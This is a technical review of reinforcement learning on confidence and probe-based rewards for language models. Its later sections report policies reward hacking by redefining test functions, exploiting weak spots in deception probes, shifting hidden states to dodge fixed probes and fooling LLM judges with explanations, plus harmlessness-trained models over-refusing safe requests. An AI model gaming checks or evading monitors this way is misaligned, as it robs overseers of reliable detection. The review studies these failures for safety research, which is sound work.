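He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, using training sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run made 600 updates, each on a batch of 32 problems. The policy stayed stable with training sets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds.

A small training set may teach the policy isolated answers without changing its general behavior. After 600 updates, the policy's divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

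A simpler explanation may be that using a small dataset is a form of early stopping. With 32 problems, each one appears in every update, so the votes soon become unanimous and GRPO has no signal left to train on. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

Test-time training fits within these limits because a test usually has few problems. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without using the answers, accuracy rose and then held steady, and AIME 2024 scores also improved. When they trained on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as it usually does.

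They then chose 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 updates, every majority vote was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The improvement can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. A run with random rewards on the same problems would have shown whether the votes contributed anything.

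### Confidence rewards for programming

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested confidence rewards on programming. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look quite different. They trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 competition problems with 16 samples per problem. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with rewards from running test cases.

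Three of the four rewards were self-certainty, average token entropy and average log-probability. The fourth, probability disparity, is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens.

The entropy reward did best early on, reaching 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% for GRPO after 100. Scores for all four confidence rewards later levelled off or declined, with self-certainty falling to 9.3% by update 200. Knowing to stop at update 30 would have required checking programs against tests. At update 80, with a longer limit on answers, GRPO had a pass@1 of 17.9% and a pass@8 of 30.8%, compared with 14.7% and 26.9% for the best confidence reward.

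Some of the failures in the programming experiment differed from those in mathematics. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards in He and colleagues' experiments, but training with it led to the largest decline here. Average entropy and log-probability had produced repetitive text in mathematics, but in programming, answers first became shorter with all four rewards, falling from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by update 100. GRPO's answers were still about 5,300 tokens long.

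A likely reason is that program code is more predictable than the reasoning before it. If an answer has 7,000 reasoning tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and 300 code tokens with an average of 0.1, the overall average is 0.48. Cutting the reasoning to 500 tokens lowers the average to 0.35, which raises the reward even if the program gets worse. In longer runs, three of the rewards instead produced answers that filled almost the whole 8,192-token limit.

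Training also made confidence less informative. After 105 updates with self-certainty, the policy was more confident in both right and wrong programs, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the policy trained with GRPO.

Small domain-specific datasets only delayed these problems. When Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems themselves, answers became much shorter at around update 70, and accuracy with self-certainty as the reward fell from 16% to 10%. The test-time runs by He and colleagues used majority voting, so the task may not be the only reason the two sets of results differ.

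Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and, in two cases, added a reward assigned at random. The table gives pass@1 on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025.

| Model | Test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, longer answers | 18.5% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1% | 17.1% | 15.5% |

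On the smallest model, random rewards beat every confidence reward, here and on AIME. Qwen3-4B is the exception, because self-certainty beat the test-case reward by 6.9 points. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but the larger 7B model didn't show the same benefit. The advantage also disappeared on newer problems, from February to May 2025, where self-certainty scored 26.3% and GRPO 26.5%.

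### Spurious rewards and model families

Even a large gain doesn't prove that a reward carried useful information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 updates, using five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
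| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from the answer key. They worked less well on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and the answer key raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the four rewards that didn't use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

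Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a behavior they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

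The Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with most of the uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL and a method that trains on a single labelled problem. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

### The clipping explanation

Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on updates, called clipping, upsets this balance. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. For an advantage $A$, GRPO maximises

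$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a positive advantage stops having an effect once the probability has risen by 20%, and a negative one stops once it has fallen by 20%.

If a token's probability starts at 0.02, clipping stops upward pushes once it reaches 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.90, the upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, so clipping never stops its upward pushes, though it does stop downward pushes at 0.72. This creates a net push towards tokens the policy already favours, including those that begin code reasoning.

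To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to make a single update from each batch, so that $\rho$ was always 1. Random rewards then no longer reliably improved accuracy, which rose or fell depending on the random seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. In their repeated runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update terms were at least 17 times larger than the clipping correction. The repeated runs are stronger evidence than this calculation, which ignores the direction of the terms. A small push that always goes the same way adds up over many updates, while large random pushes can cancel out.

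Both groups find that clipping makes the policy's likely outputs even more likely. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall with clipping and rise without it, but accuracy could improve in either case.

They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are right, a perfect verifier gives the right answers a combined reward of $n(1-n/G)$ above the group average. Random rewards reduce this by the same amount on average. With 12 right answers out of 16, both amounts are 3. This may explain why results fluctuate less for strong models, but it can't explain why their accuracy rises.

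Chen and colleagues found a gain outside the Qwen family. Random rewards without clipping raised the MATH500 score of a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before training broke down around update 150. The gain was similar with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, so a model's earlier training may matter more than its family.

In papers that tested only Qwen models, the gain over the starting model is a poor measure of what the reward contributed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, majority voting produced a gain of 27.1 points but beat random rewards by 5.7, which is a better estimate of the votes' contribution. RENT's tests on Llama and Mistral models are therefore more informative. This problem affects the attention-weighting experiments less because they compare the new weights with ordinary GRPO on the same model and with the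 same verifier.

### Keeping a verifier in the reward

In Jin and colleagues' main experiment, GRPO with test cases stayed stable with 8, 12 or 16 samples per problem and finished at 15.3–15.6% accuracy. Under the same conditions, accuracy eventually fell from its peak with every confidence reward.

Confidence training was also tested as a warm-up before 40 updates with test cases. With a warm-up of 50 self-certainty updates, the policy finished at 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch. With 105, it finished at only 12.0%. The longer warm-up did less lasting damage with the entropy reward, where the figures were 15.1% and 14.8%. A short warm-up reduces the number of programs that need testing, but it didn't improve the final result.

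An imperfect verifier can still be useful. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and explains that random errors mainly weaken the signal. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers still earn 0.7 more reward on average (0.9 − 0.2). In one experiment the review cites, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

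Errors that the policy can trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A confidence reward can have this type of error too, because the policy can learn which kinds of text raise its score.

He et al. had the policy check its own answers to Countdown puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, and used its judgments as the reward. This produced higher accuracy than using average log-probability as the reward. Reward accuracy dipped around update 200 but recovered. The method depended on the policy's ability to follow instructions, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

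### What a convincing test needs

A fair comparison gives each method the same computing budget, including any extra passes through the network and any tuning. For test-time training, the baselines should include a majority vote from the starting model, with as many samples as training would have used. The comparison should also account for prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the improvement from better prompting alone.

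The experiment should also include a reward with the useful information removed. One way is to compute the confidence scores as usual, then shuffle them among the answers to each question. GRPO then produces the same set of advantages but assigns them to the answers at random. If accuracy rises as much as it does with the unshuffled scores, confidence didn't cause the improvement.

Experiments need several random seeds because Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping could improve or get worse by chance. The models should come from more than one family and include some that random rewards don't improve. If training has to stop before it collapses, the stopping rule can't use the test answers.

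Average accuracy can stay the same while a policy's answers become less varied. Suppose a policy solves each of two problems half the time, so its average accuracy is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it solve one every time and never solve the other, average accuracy is still 50%, but pass@8 falls to 50%. Jin and colleagues saw a drop of this kind with probability disparity, when pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between updates 80 and 105.

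None of the 2026 comparisons described so far meets the full standard. Jin and colleagues report pass@k and include random rewards for some models, but all their models derive from Qwen and they don't mention repeated runs. He and colleagues cover three model families and repeat the small-dataset runs with three seeds, but they have no random-reward control. The span-masking study by Khandoga and colleagues comes closer for token weights. It uses three seeds, includes random and inverted weights, and covers both Qwen and Llama models, but its gains were small and training took longer than for the baseline.

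On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty rewards outperformed test-case rewards, which is the most favourable result for confidence rewards in programming. But Qwen3-4B is the only model in the study without a random-reward control, so it would be a good place to start a stricter test.

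## How a policy comes to exploit an internal score

A score that ranks a policy's answers well can still be a poor reward, because training changes the answers. A probe that gives careful-sounding answers high scores does little harm when it is used to choose among samples, as long as those answers are usually right. But training the policy on the same score makes careful-sounding answers more common whether or not they are right, until the style is no longer a sign of correctness.

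### Three ways to raise a score

A policy can raise an internal score without getting better at the task. It can adopt surface habits, such as stock phrases, that were associated with high scores in the probe's training data. Its hidden states can shift so that the same text scores higher than before. It can also write text unlike anything in the probe's training data, for which the score may mean very little. Some confidence rewards led to endless repetition, an extreme case of such text.

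Comparing two networks on the same text separates shifting hidden states from the other two. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi_\theta$ the trained one, and let $s_0$ and $s_\theta$ be the scores computed with their hidden states. The change in the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s_0]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[s_\theta-s_0]$$

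The part in large brackets is the change due to new text, with all text scored by the old network. The last term is the change due to new hidden states. Suppose the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new answers average 0.8 when scored by the old network. Then the new text accounts for 0.3 of the rise, some of which may be real improvement, and the new hidden states account for the other 0.1.

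Different designs leave different routes open.

| Source of the score | Surface habits | Shifting hidden states | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy with a fixed probe | Open | Closed | Open |
| Current policy, score used as a plain number | Open | Open | Open |
| Current policy, gradient passes through the score | Open | Open, and the update pushes towards it | Open |
| Current policy, probe refitted on old labelled text | Open | Harder | Open |
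| Current policy, probe refitted on new labelled answers | Harder | Harder | Harder |

The last row describes the Attention Process Reward Model, which Han and colleagues kept training on the latest policy's answers. This continued training offers the broadest protection, but it requires labels for those answers.

Zhao and colleagues found that a policy can exploit a score even when a frozen copy of the model computes it. When a fixed base model computed self-certainty, the policy learned at around update 100 to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This padding raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed. In the same test, self-certainty computed by the current policy stayed stable, which they attribute to the score changing along with the policy. So freezing the scorer isn't always safer, although the live score also led to a decline in longer runs by He and colleagues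 and by Jin and colleagues.

### A nearly perfect probe on Countdown

In a student project at Stanford University, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested one probe as a way to choose answers and as a reward. The task was again Countdown, in which the model must use each of three or four numbers exactly once. A verifier gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer and 0 for anything else.

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned on example solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained it on the verifier's reward for 100 updates with RLOO. RLOO resembles GRPO, but it uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as each answer's baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy on a 50-problem test rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

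They then fitted a linear probe to this policy's hidden states at the marker between its reasoning and its answer. On 406 other problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one 98% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. On the half of the problems where the probe's score was highest, the model was right 98% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.97 and a gain of 8.6 points.

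Next, they made the probe's score the only reward. Run A started from the verifier-trained policy, whose answers the probe had been trained on, and Run B started from the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The verifier still scored the answers, but those scores did not affect training.

| Update | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
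| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the verifier's score began to fall after about 30 updates. In run B, it fell almost immediately, perhaps because the probe had never been trained on that model's answers.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report drops of 25 points in run A and 22 in run B, but these figures use different measures. The 25 points are the drop in the average verifier score, which is smaller than it would otherwise be because well-formed wrong answers still earn 0.1. The 22 points are the drop in accuracy on new problems, counting only the first answer in each response. On that measure, run A fell 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%, and run B fell 22, from 29.0% to 7.3%.

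### What the policy learned to write

To find out how the score rose, they counted seven kinds of stock phrasing in the reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. The verifier-trained policy used an average of 2.0 of the seven kinds, and the run B policy used 4.3. The share of responses with at least three rose from 15% to 100%.

In the verifier-trained policy's responses, the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. The reported figures imply that responses with three or more kinds were correct about 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall. After run B, every response had at least three kinds, but only 8% were correct. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the run B policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

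This explains why accuracy might stop improving, but not why it fell. One possible reason is that a probability can't go above 1. Suppose a probe starts from log-odds of −2, adds 4 if the answer is right, and adds 6 if the reasoning has the stock style.

| Answer | Plain style | Stock style |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Right | 0.88 | 0.9997 |

Correct answers score 0.76 higher than wrong ones in plain style but only 0.02 higher in stock style, so once the policy has adopted stock style, the reward does almost nothing to preserve its arithmetic. Correct answers in stock style still score highest, so the policy that maximizes this reward would answer correctly, but such a small difference does very little to steer training toward it.

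The evidence that stock phrases were the cause is suggestive. The phrases spread as the score rose, but Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't add them to plain wrong answers to see whether the score went up. The two runs also differed in other ways. The run A policy learned to give many answers in one response, while the run B policy gave one.

The experiment also cannot rule out shifts in the hidden states. The probe read a reference model that stayed fixed within each round of training, but the software reloaded that model from the latest checkpoint between rounds. Scoring the final answers with the original network would have separated the effect of these shifts from the effect of changes in the answers.

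### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe can detect correctness from something that plays no part in producing the answer. To test for this, Yeung and Ramaswamy used steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state and letting the model continue from there. At the end of the reasoning, they changed the hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\overline{\|h\|}\,v$$

where $v$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, $\overline{\|h\|}$ is the average length of the hidden states and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the policy used this direction to get answers right, pushing along it should help more than pushing in a random direction. They ran the test on about 100 partly written responses, first with the verifier-trained policy and then with the policy from run A.

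| Strength $\alpha$ | Before: probe direction | Before: random | After: probe direction | After: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Before probe training, the probe's direction had no clear advantage over a random direction. Afterwards, it did 8.3 points better than the random direction at a strength of 1. Another direction that also predicted correctness, but that training had not rewarded, did 1.5 points worse than the random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training on the probe gave its direction some control over the policy's answers.

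I don't think the data support that. Compared with no steering, the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, so most of the 8.3-point gap comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. With about 100 responses, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Before training, the random direction scored 7.2 points higher than the probe's, and the paper treats that gap as noise.

### Keeping the verifier in charge

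They also propose three ways to use the probe in training while the verifier still judges the answers. One is to use it as the baseline. If $r_i$ is the verifier's reward for answer $i$ and $v_j$ is the probe's score for answer $j$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j$$

An answer's own probe score doesn't appear in its advantage, so the policy gains nothing by raising that score. This kind of baseline leaves the average update unchanged even if the probe is wrong, but a bad baseline makes the updates noisier. If the probe gave every answer 0.99, right answers would have an advantage of 0.01 and wrong ones about −0.9, so nearly all the learning would come from penalties. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this variant but did not run a comparison, so the case for it is theoretical.

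They did train with the other two variants, starting from the fine-tuned model. The accuracy figures are for the first answer in each response.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Answers per response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Verifier multiplied by probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Verifier, on the four of eight responses with the highest probe scores | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Multiplying the two scores limits a wrong answer to a reward of 0.1, however high its probe score. A wrong answer can still earn more than a right one. For example, a wrong answer with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.09, while a right answer with a score of 0.05 earns 0.05. With such an accurate probe, this should be rare. The policy can still gain from stock phrases, but now it also has to get the answer right to earn more than 0.1.

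In the selector variant, the four responses with the lowest probe scores have no effect on the update. The policy learned to give fewer answers, averaging 0.91 per response, so at least 9% of responses contained none. Yeung and Ramaswamy nonetheless describe this change as committing early and getting it right.

Neither gain in accuracy is statistically significant when each problem counts once, so these runs show only that accuracy didn't collapse. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude more broadly that training goes better the less the probe influences the policy's updates. But both successful variants also kept the verifier, which alone may explain the difference. The reward and steering experiments cover one task, one algorithm and one very small model.

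### Gradients through the score

In all of these variants, the probe's score enters training as a plain number. The alternative is to let the gradient pass through the score's calculation, which Fel and colleagues tested on their file-reading task. An update can then raise the score of an answer already written without comparing it to a better one.

Self-certainty shows the difference clearly. For one prediction over a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the gradient of self-certainty with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

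$$\frac{\partial r_{cert}}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v) - \frac{1}{|V|}$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the gradients are +0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. The most likely token becomes more likely, regardless of which token the policy sampled or whether the answer was good. As that token's probability approaches 1, its gradient approaches 0.75 rather than zero, so the score can keep growing without limit.

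A policy-gradient update, the kind GRPO makes, has a different form. If the policy drew token $y$ in an answer with advantage $A$, the gradient is

$$A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y] - \pi(v)\big)$$

Suppose the policy drew the second token, and the whole answer was more certain than the others in its group, which gave it an advantage of +1. The gradients are then −0.70, +0.90, −0.10 and −0.10, so the update makes the policy less certain at this position. If all the answers in a group are equally certain, their advantages are zero and the policy does not change.

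Zhao and colleagues compared optimising self-certainty directly with optimising it by policy gradient. The direct method raised accuracy at first, which suggests that certainty contains useful information, but performance then collapsed. The policy-gradient version, Intuitor, trained stably and ended with higher accuracy. Given the declines in other groups' longer runs, policy gradients probably slow the exploitation of a confidence score rather than prevent it.

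### Results from larger models

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied the same problem with Qwen3-4B, running each experiment ten times. In their main task, the policy wrote programs and could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. A probe trained on general examples of deception read the policy's hidden states. Training subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged a program, but the policy still ended up cheating in most runs.

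To see how, they scored the same programs with both the starting network and the trained one, as in the formula at the start of this section. The policy first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Its hidden states began to shift only after cheating had become common. The penalty was a plain number, so hidden states can shift without a gradient through the score.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. This is because of how the rewards were set. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if flagged. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9(3) = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns 0.5 + 0.35(3) − 0.1(3) = 1.25. But if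 the policy finds a form of cheating that a real monitor catches only 30% of the time, cheating earns 2.6. A monitor's average accuracy before training is weak evidence of whether it has such a weak spot.

Monitors that read only the text also have weaknesses. When a language model judged the programs, the share of cheating programs followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was slightly worse at catching those with an explanation.

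These results suggest that giving a probe as little influence as possible isn't always best. Dropping flagged programs from training, much as the Countdown selector drops low-scoring responses, kept the hidden states from shifting, but the policy still learned to cheat by exploiting the probe's existing mistakes. Light penalties didn't stop cheating at all. Heavier penalties worked better, but with the heaviest, which also grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up writing only wrong programs.

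Other experiments show that an internal score can work even when it is the whole reward. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its refusal behaviour to give fewer harmful answers. The reward came from a frozen copy of each model and measured how far the hidden states lay along the direction from safe answers to harmful ones. A separate penalty kept the policy close to its starting behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 for both models, which kept at least 95% of their performance on general benchmarks. Prasad and colleagues likewise reported no exploitation of their hallucination probes.

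The outcomes probably differ because some of the real goals are harder to meet than others. A policy can make its answers harmless by refusing, and it can withdraw a false claim without knowing the truth, but it can't solve an arithmetic puzzle just by changing its manner. When the honest way to raise the score is easy, training is less likely to find another. The file-reading experiment by Fel and colleagues fits this explanation, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, and the policy could learn this instead of opening the forbidden file. The change in behaviour seems to have been real, since in chess puzzles the trained policies also opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% for the starting model.

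When a goal is easy to meet, a policy can also score well with unhelpful answers. The policies trained for harmlessness refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with about 2% before training. When Fel and colleagues continued training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well because they were harmless.

When a probe reads the policy being trained, freezing the probe's weights doesn't stop the policy's hidden states from changing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026), the gradient passed through the probe into the current policy. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the policy moved its hidden states to the side of the boundary that the probe classified as safe, but it continued to give harmful answers. Refitting the probe after every update reduced harmful answers substantially.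 Each refit used the same labelled text, so the probe could adjust to changes in the hidden states but couldn't learn about new kinds of answers. One trained model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

When Fel and colleagues repeated this comparison, harmfulness after 50 updates was still 0.53–0.62 with the fixed probe but had fallen to 0.05–0.07 with the refitted one. By then, the policy trained with the refitted probe answered only 36–52% of safe requests. Libon and colleagues had reported that usefulness was preserved, but they measured it with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, which can't detect whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

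## Whether a detector still works after it has been used for training

Besides supplying a reward, a probe can help a developer check a finished model for lying, cheating or other behaviour that the model's text doesn't reveal. Training on the probe's score may make the probe unreliable for this check, because the model could learn to misbehave without setting it off.

Suppose that 10% of finished models cheat, and that a probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. An unflagged model then has about a 1% chance of cheating. If training on the probe leaves just as many cheats but the probe now catches only 10% of them, that chance rises to 9.5%, so the lack of a flag is almost no evidence that a model is honest. But training may also make cheating rarer. If only 1% of models still cheat, an unflagged model again has about a 1% chance of cheating, even with the weakened probe. The probe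 would flag roughly 5% of all models in either case, so the developer would need other evidence to know whether cheating had become rarer.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on what their inspection tools report. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique", because people use those tools to find out that a model is misbehaving. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop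 ML training*, quotes both arguments and thinks they are right about straightforward training of language models.

A related argument is that detectors should be kept out of training and used only for testing. If training penalizes only bad actions, researchers can still look for their causes in the model's written reasoning and hidden states. If training also penalizes suspicious hidden states, researchers have no deeper level to check. The bad behaviour may be gone, or it may have moved somewhere the detectors can't read. The second is a real possibility, because experiments have shown that models can learn to evade monitors.

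Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, argues for such training in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again, without seeing what each example teaches. His example is mathematics solutions written in pirate speech, which teach a model both mathematics and pirate speech. Interpretability tools could separate the two, so that the developer could keep only the mathematics. He accepts that deleting the pirate part of each update fails, because the model learns it another way. He argues that methods should instead give gradient descent an acceptable alternative, a principle he calls "not fighting backprop".

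McGrath suggests keeping the test independent by training with tools that need little compute and testing with different ones that need more. The training tools might be sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features. The testing tools might be activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. He concedes that the tools may rest on shared assumptions about how networks store information, in which case one kind of evasion could defeat them all. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in whether detectors still work after being used for training.

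Neel Nanda, who worked on the experiments with simulated monitors described in the last section, makes a narrower case for doing the research. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on hidden states. Hidden states might also help developers specify things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He doubts that current lie detectors are good enough to be worth reserving for testing. But he worries about methods that keep refitting a probe during training, because they may push the model towards representations that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also calls for experiments on the benefits and risks.

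Byrnes defends a design that today's language models don't have. He argues that the brain's reward system must read the brain's beliefs, because a person can feel distress merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering. In his account, rewards change what people want while prediction errors change what they believe, so the reward system puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become unreadable. In a language model, the same update can change both wants and beliefs. In February 2026, Byrnes added the correction that if a system with his design happens to come up with a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will still make it repeat that plan. Freezing the network that a probe reads doesn't prevent this either, since the policy can still find new text that scores well.

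### Refitting a probe after every update

The most direct test of Nanda's worry is the September 2026 study by Libon and colleagues, which cites him. They used probes as the only signal for changing a model's behaviour in two tasks. For harmlessness, they trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

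Each harmfulness probe learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At every update, the model wrote new answers, and the probe gave each token's hidden state $h_t$ a score $z(h_t)$, with positive scores meaning harmful. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{probe} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6. Anything at or below −1 adds nothing. The gradient passed through the probe into the model, which is the arrangement that critics fear most. A separate penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original's.

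Libon and colleagues also replaced the single probe described in the last section with a group of 16, which flagged a token if any probe in the group did.

With fixed probes, the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the hidden states for harmful and harmless text had shifted together. Suppose harmful text scores +2 on average and harmless text −2, with the boundary at zero. If all the scores shift by −4, the averages become −2 and −6, and the probe flags almost nothing. But the two groups are as far apart as before, so a new probe with its boundary at −4 would separate them. Refitting moves the boundary along with the hidden states, which helps explain why it reduced harmful answers.

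The results for honesty were arguably better. Libon and colleagues used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its beliefs when pressured.

| Detector, refitted during training | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes | 0.70 |
| 16 linear probes | 0.75 |

The trained models' answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise that the original had accepted. These scores are probably a little high, because Libon and colleagues used the same 100 prompts to choose which saved version of each model to report. In the harmlessness task, at most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. Much of the text was broken, especially Mistral's, so some of the drop in harmfulness came from incoherent writing.

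They then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and tested the probes on held-out labelled text. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and property | Original model | Trained with one probe | Trained with 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

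So both properties could still be read from the model. After training against a fixed probe, the model was just as easy to read with a new probe, even though the old one had failed. When Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe from scratch after every update, some later layers became harder to read, which fits Nanda's worry, but most layers were unaffected.

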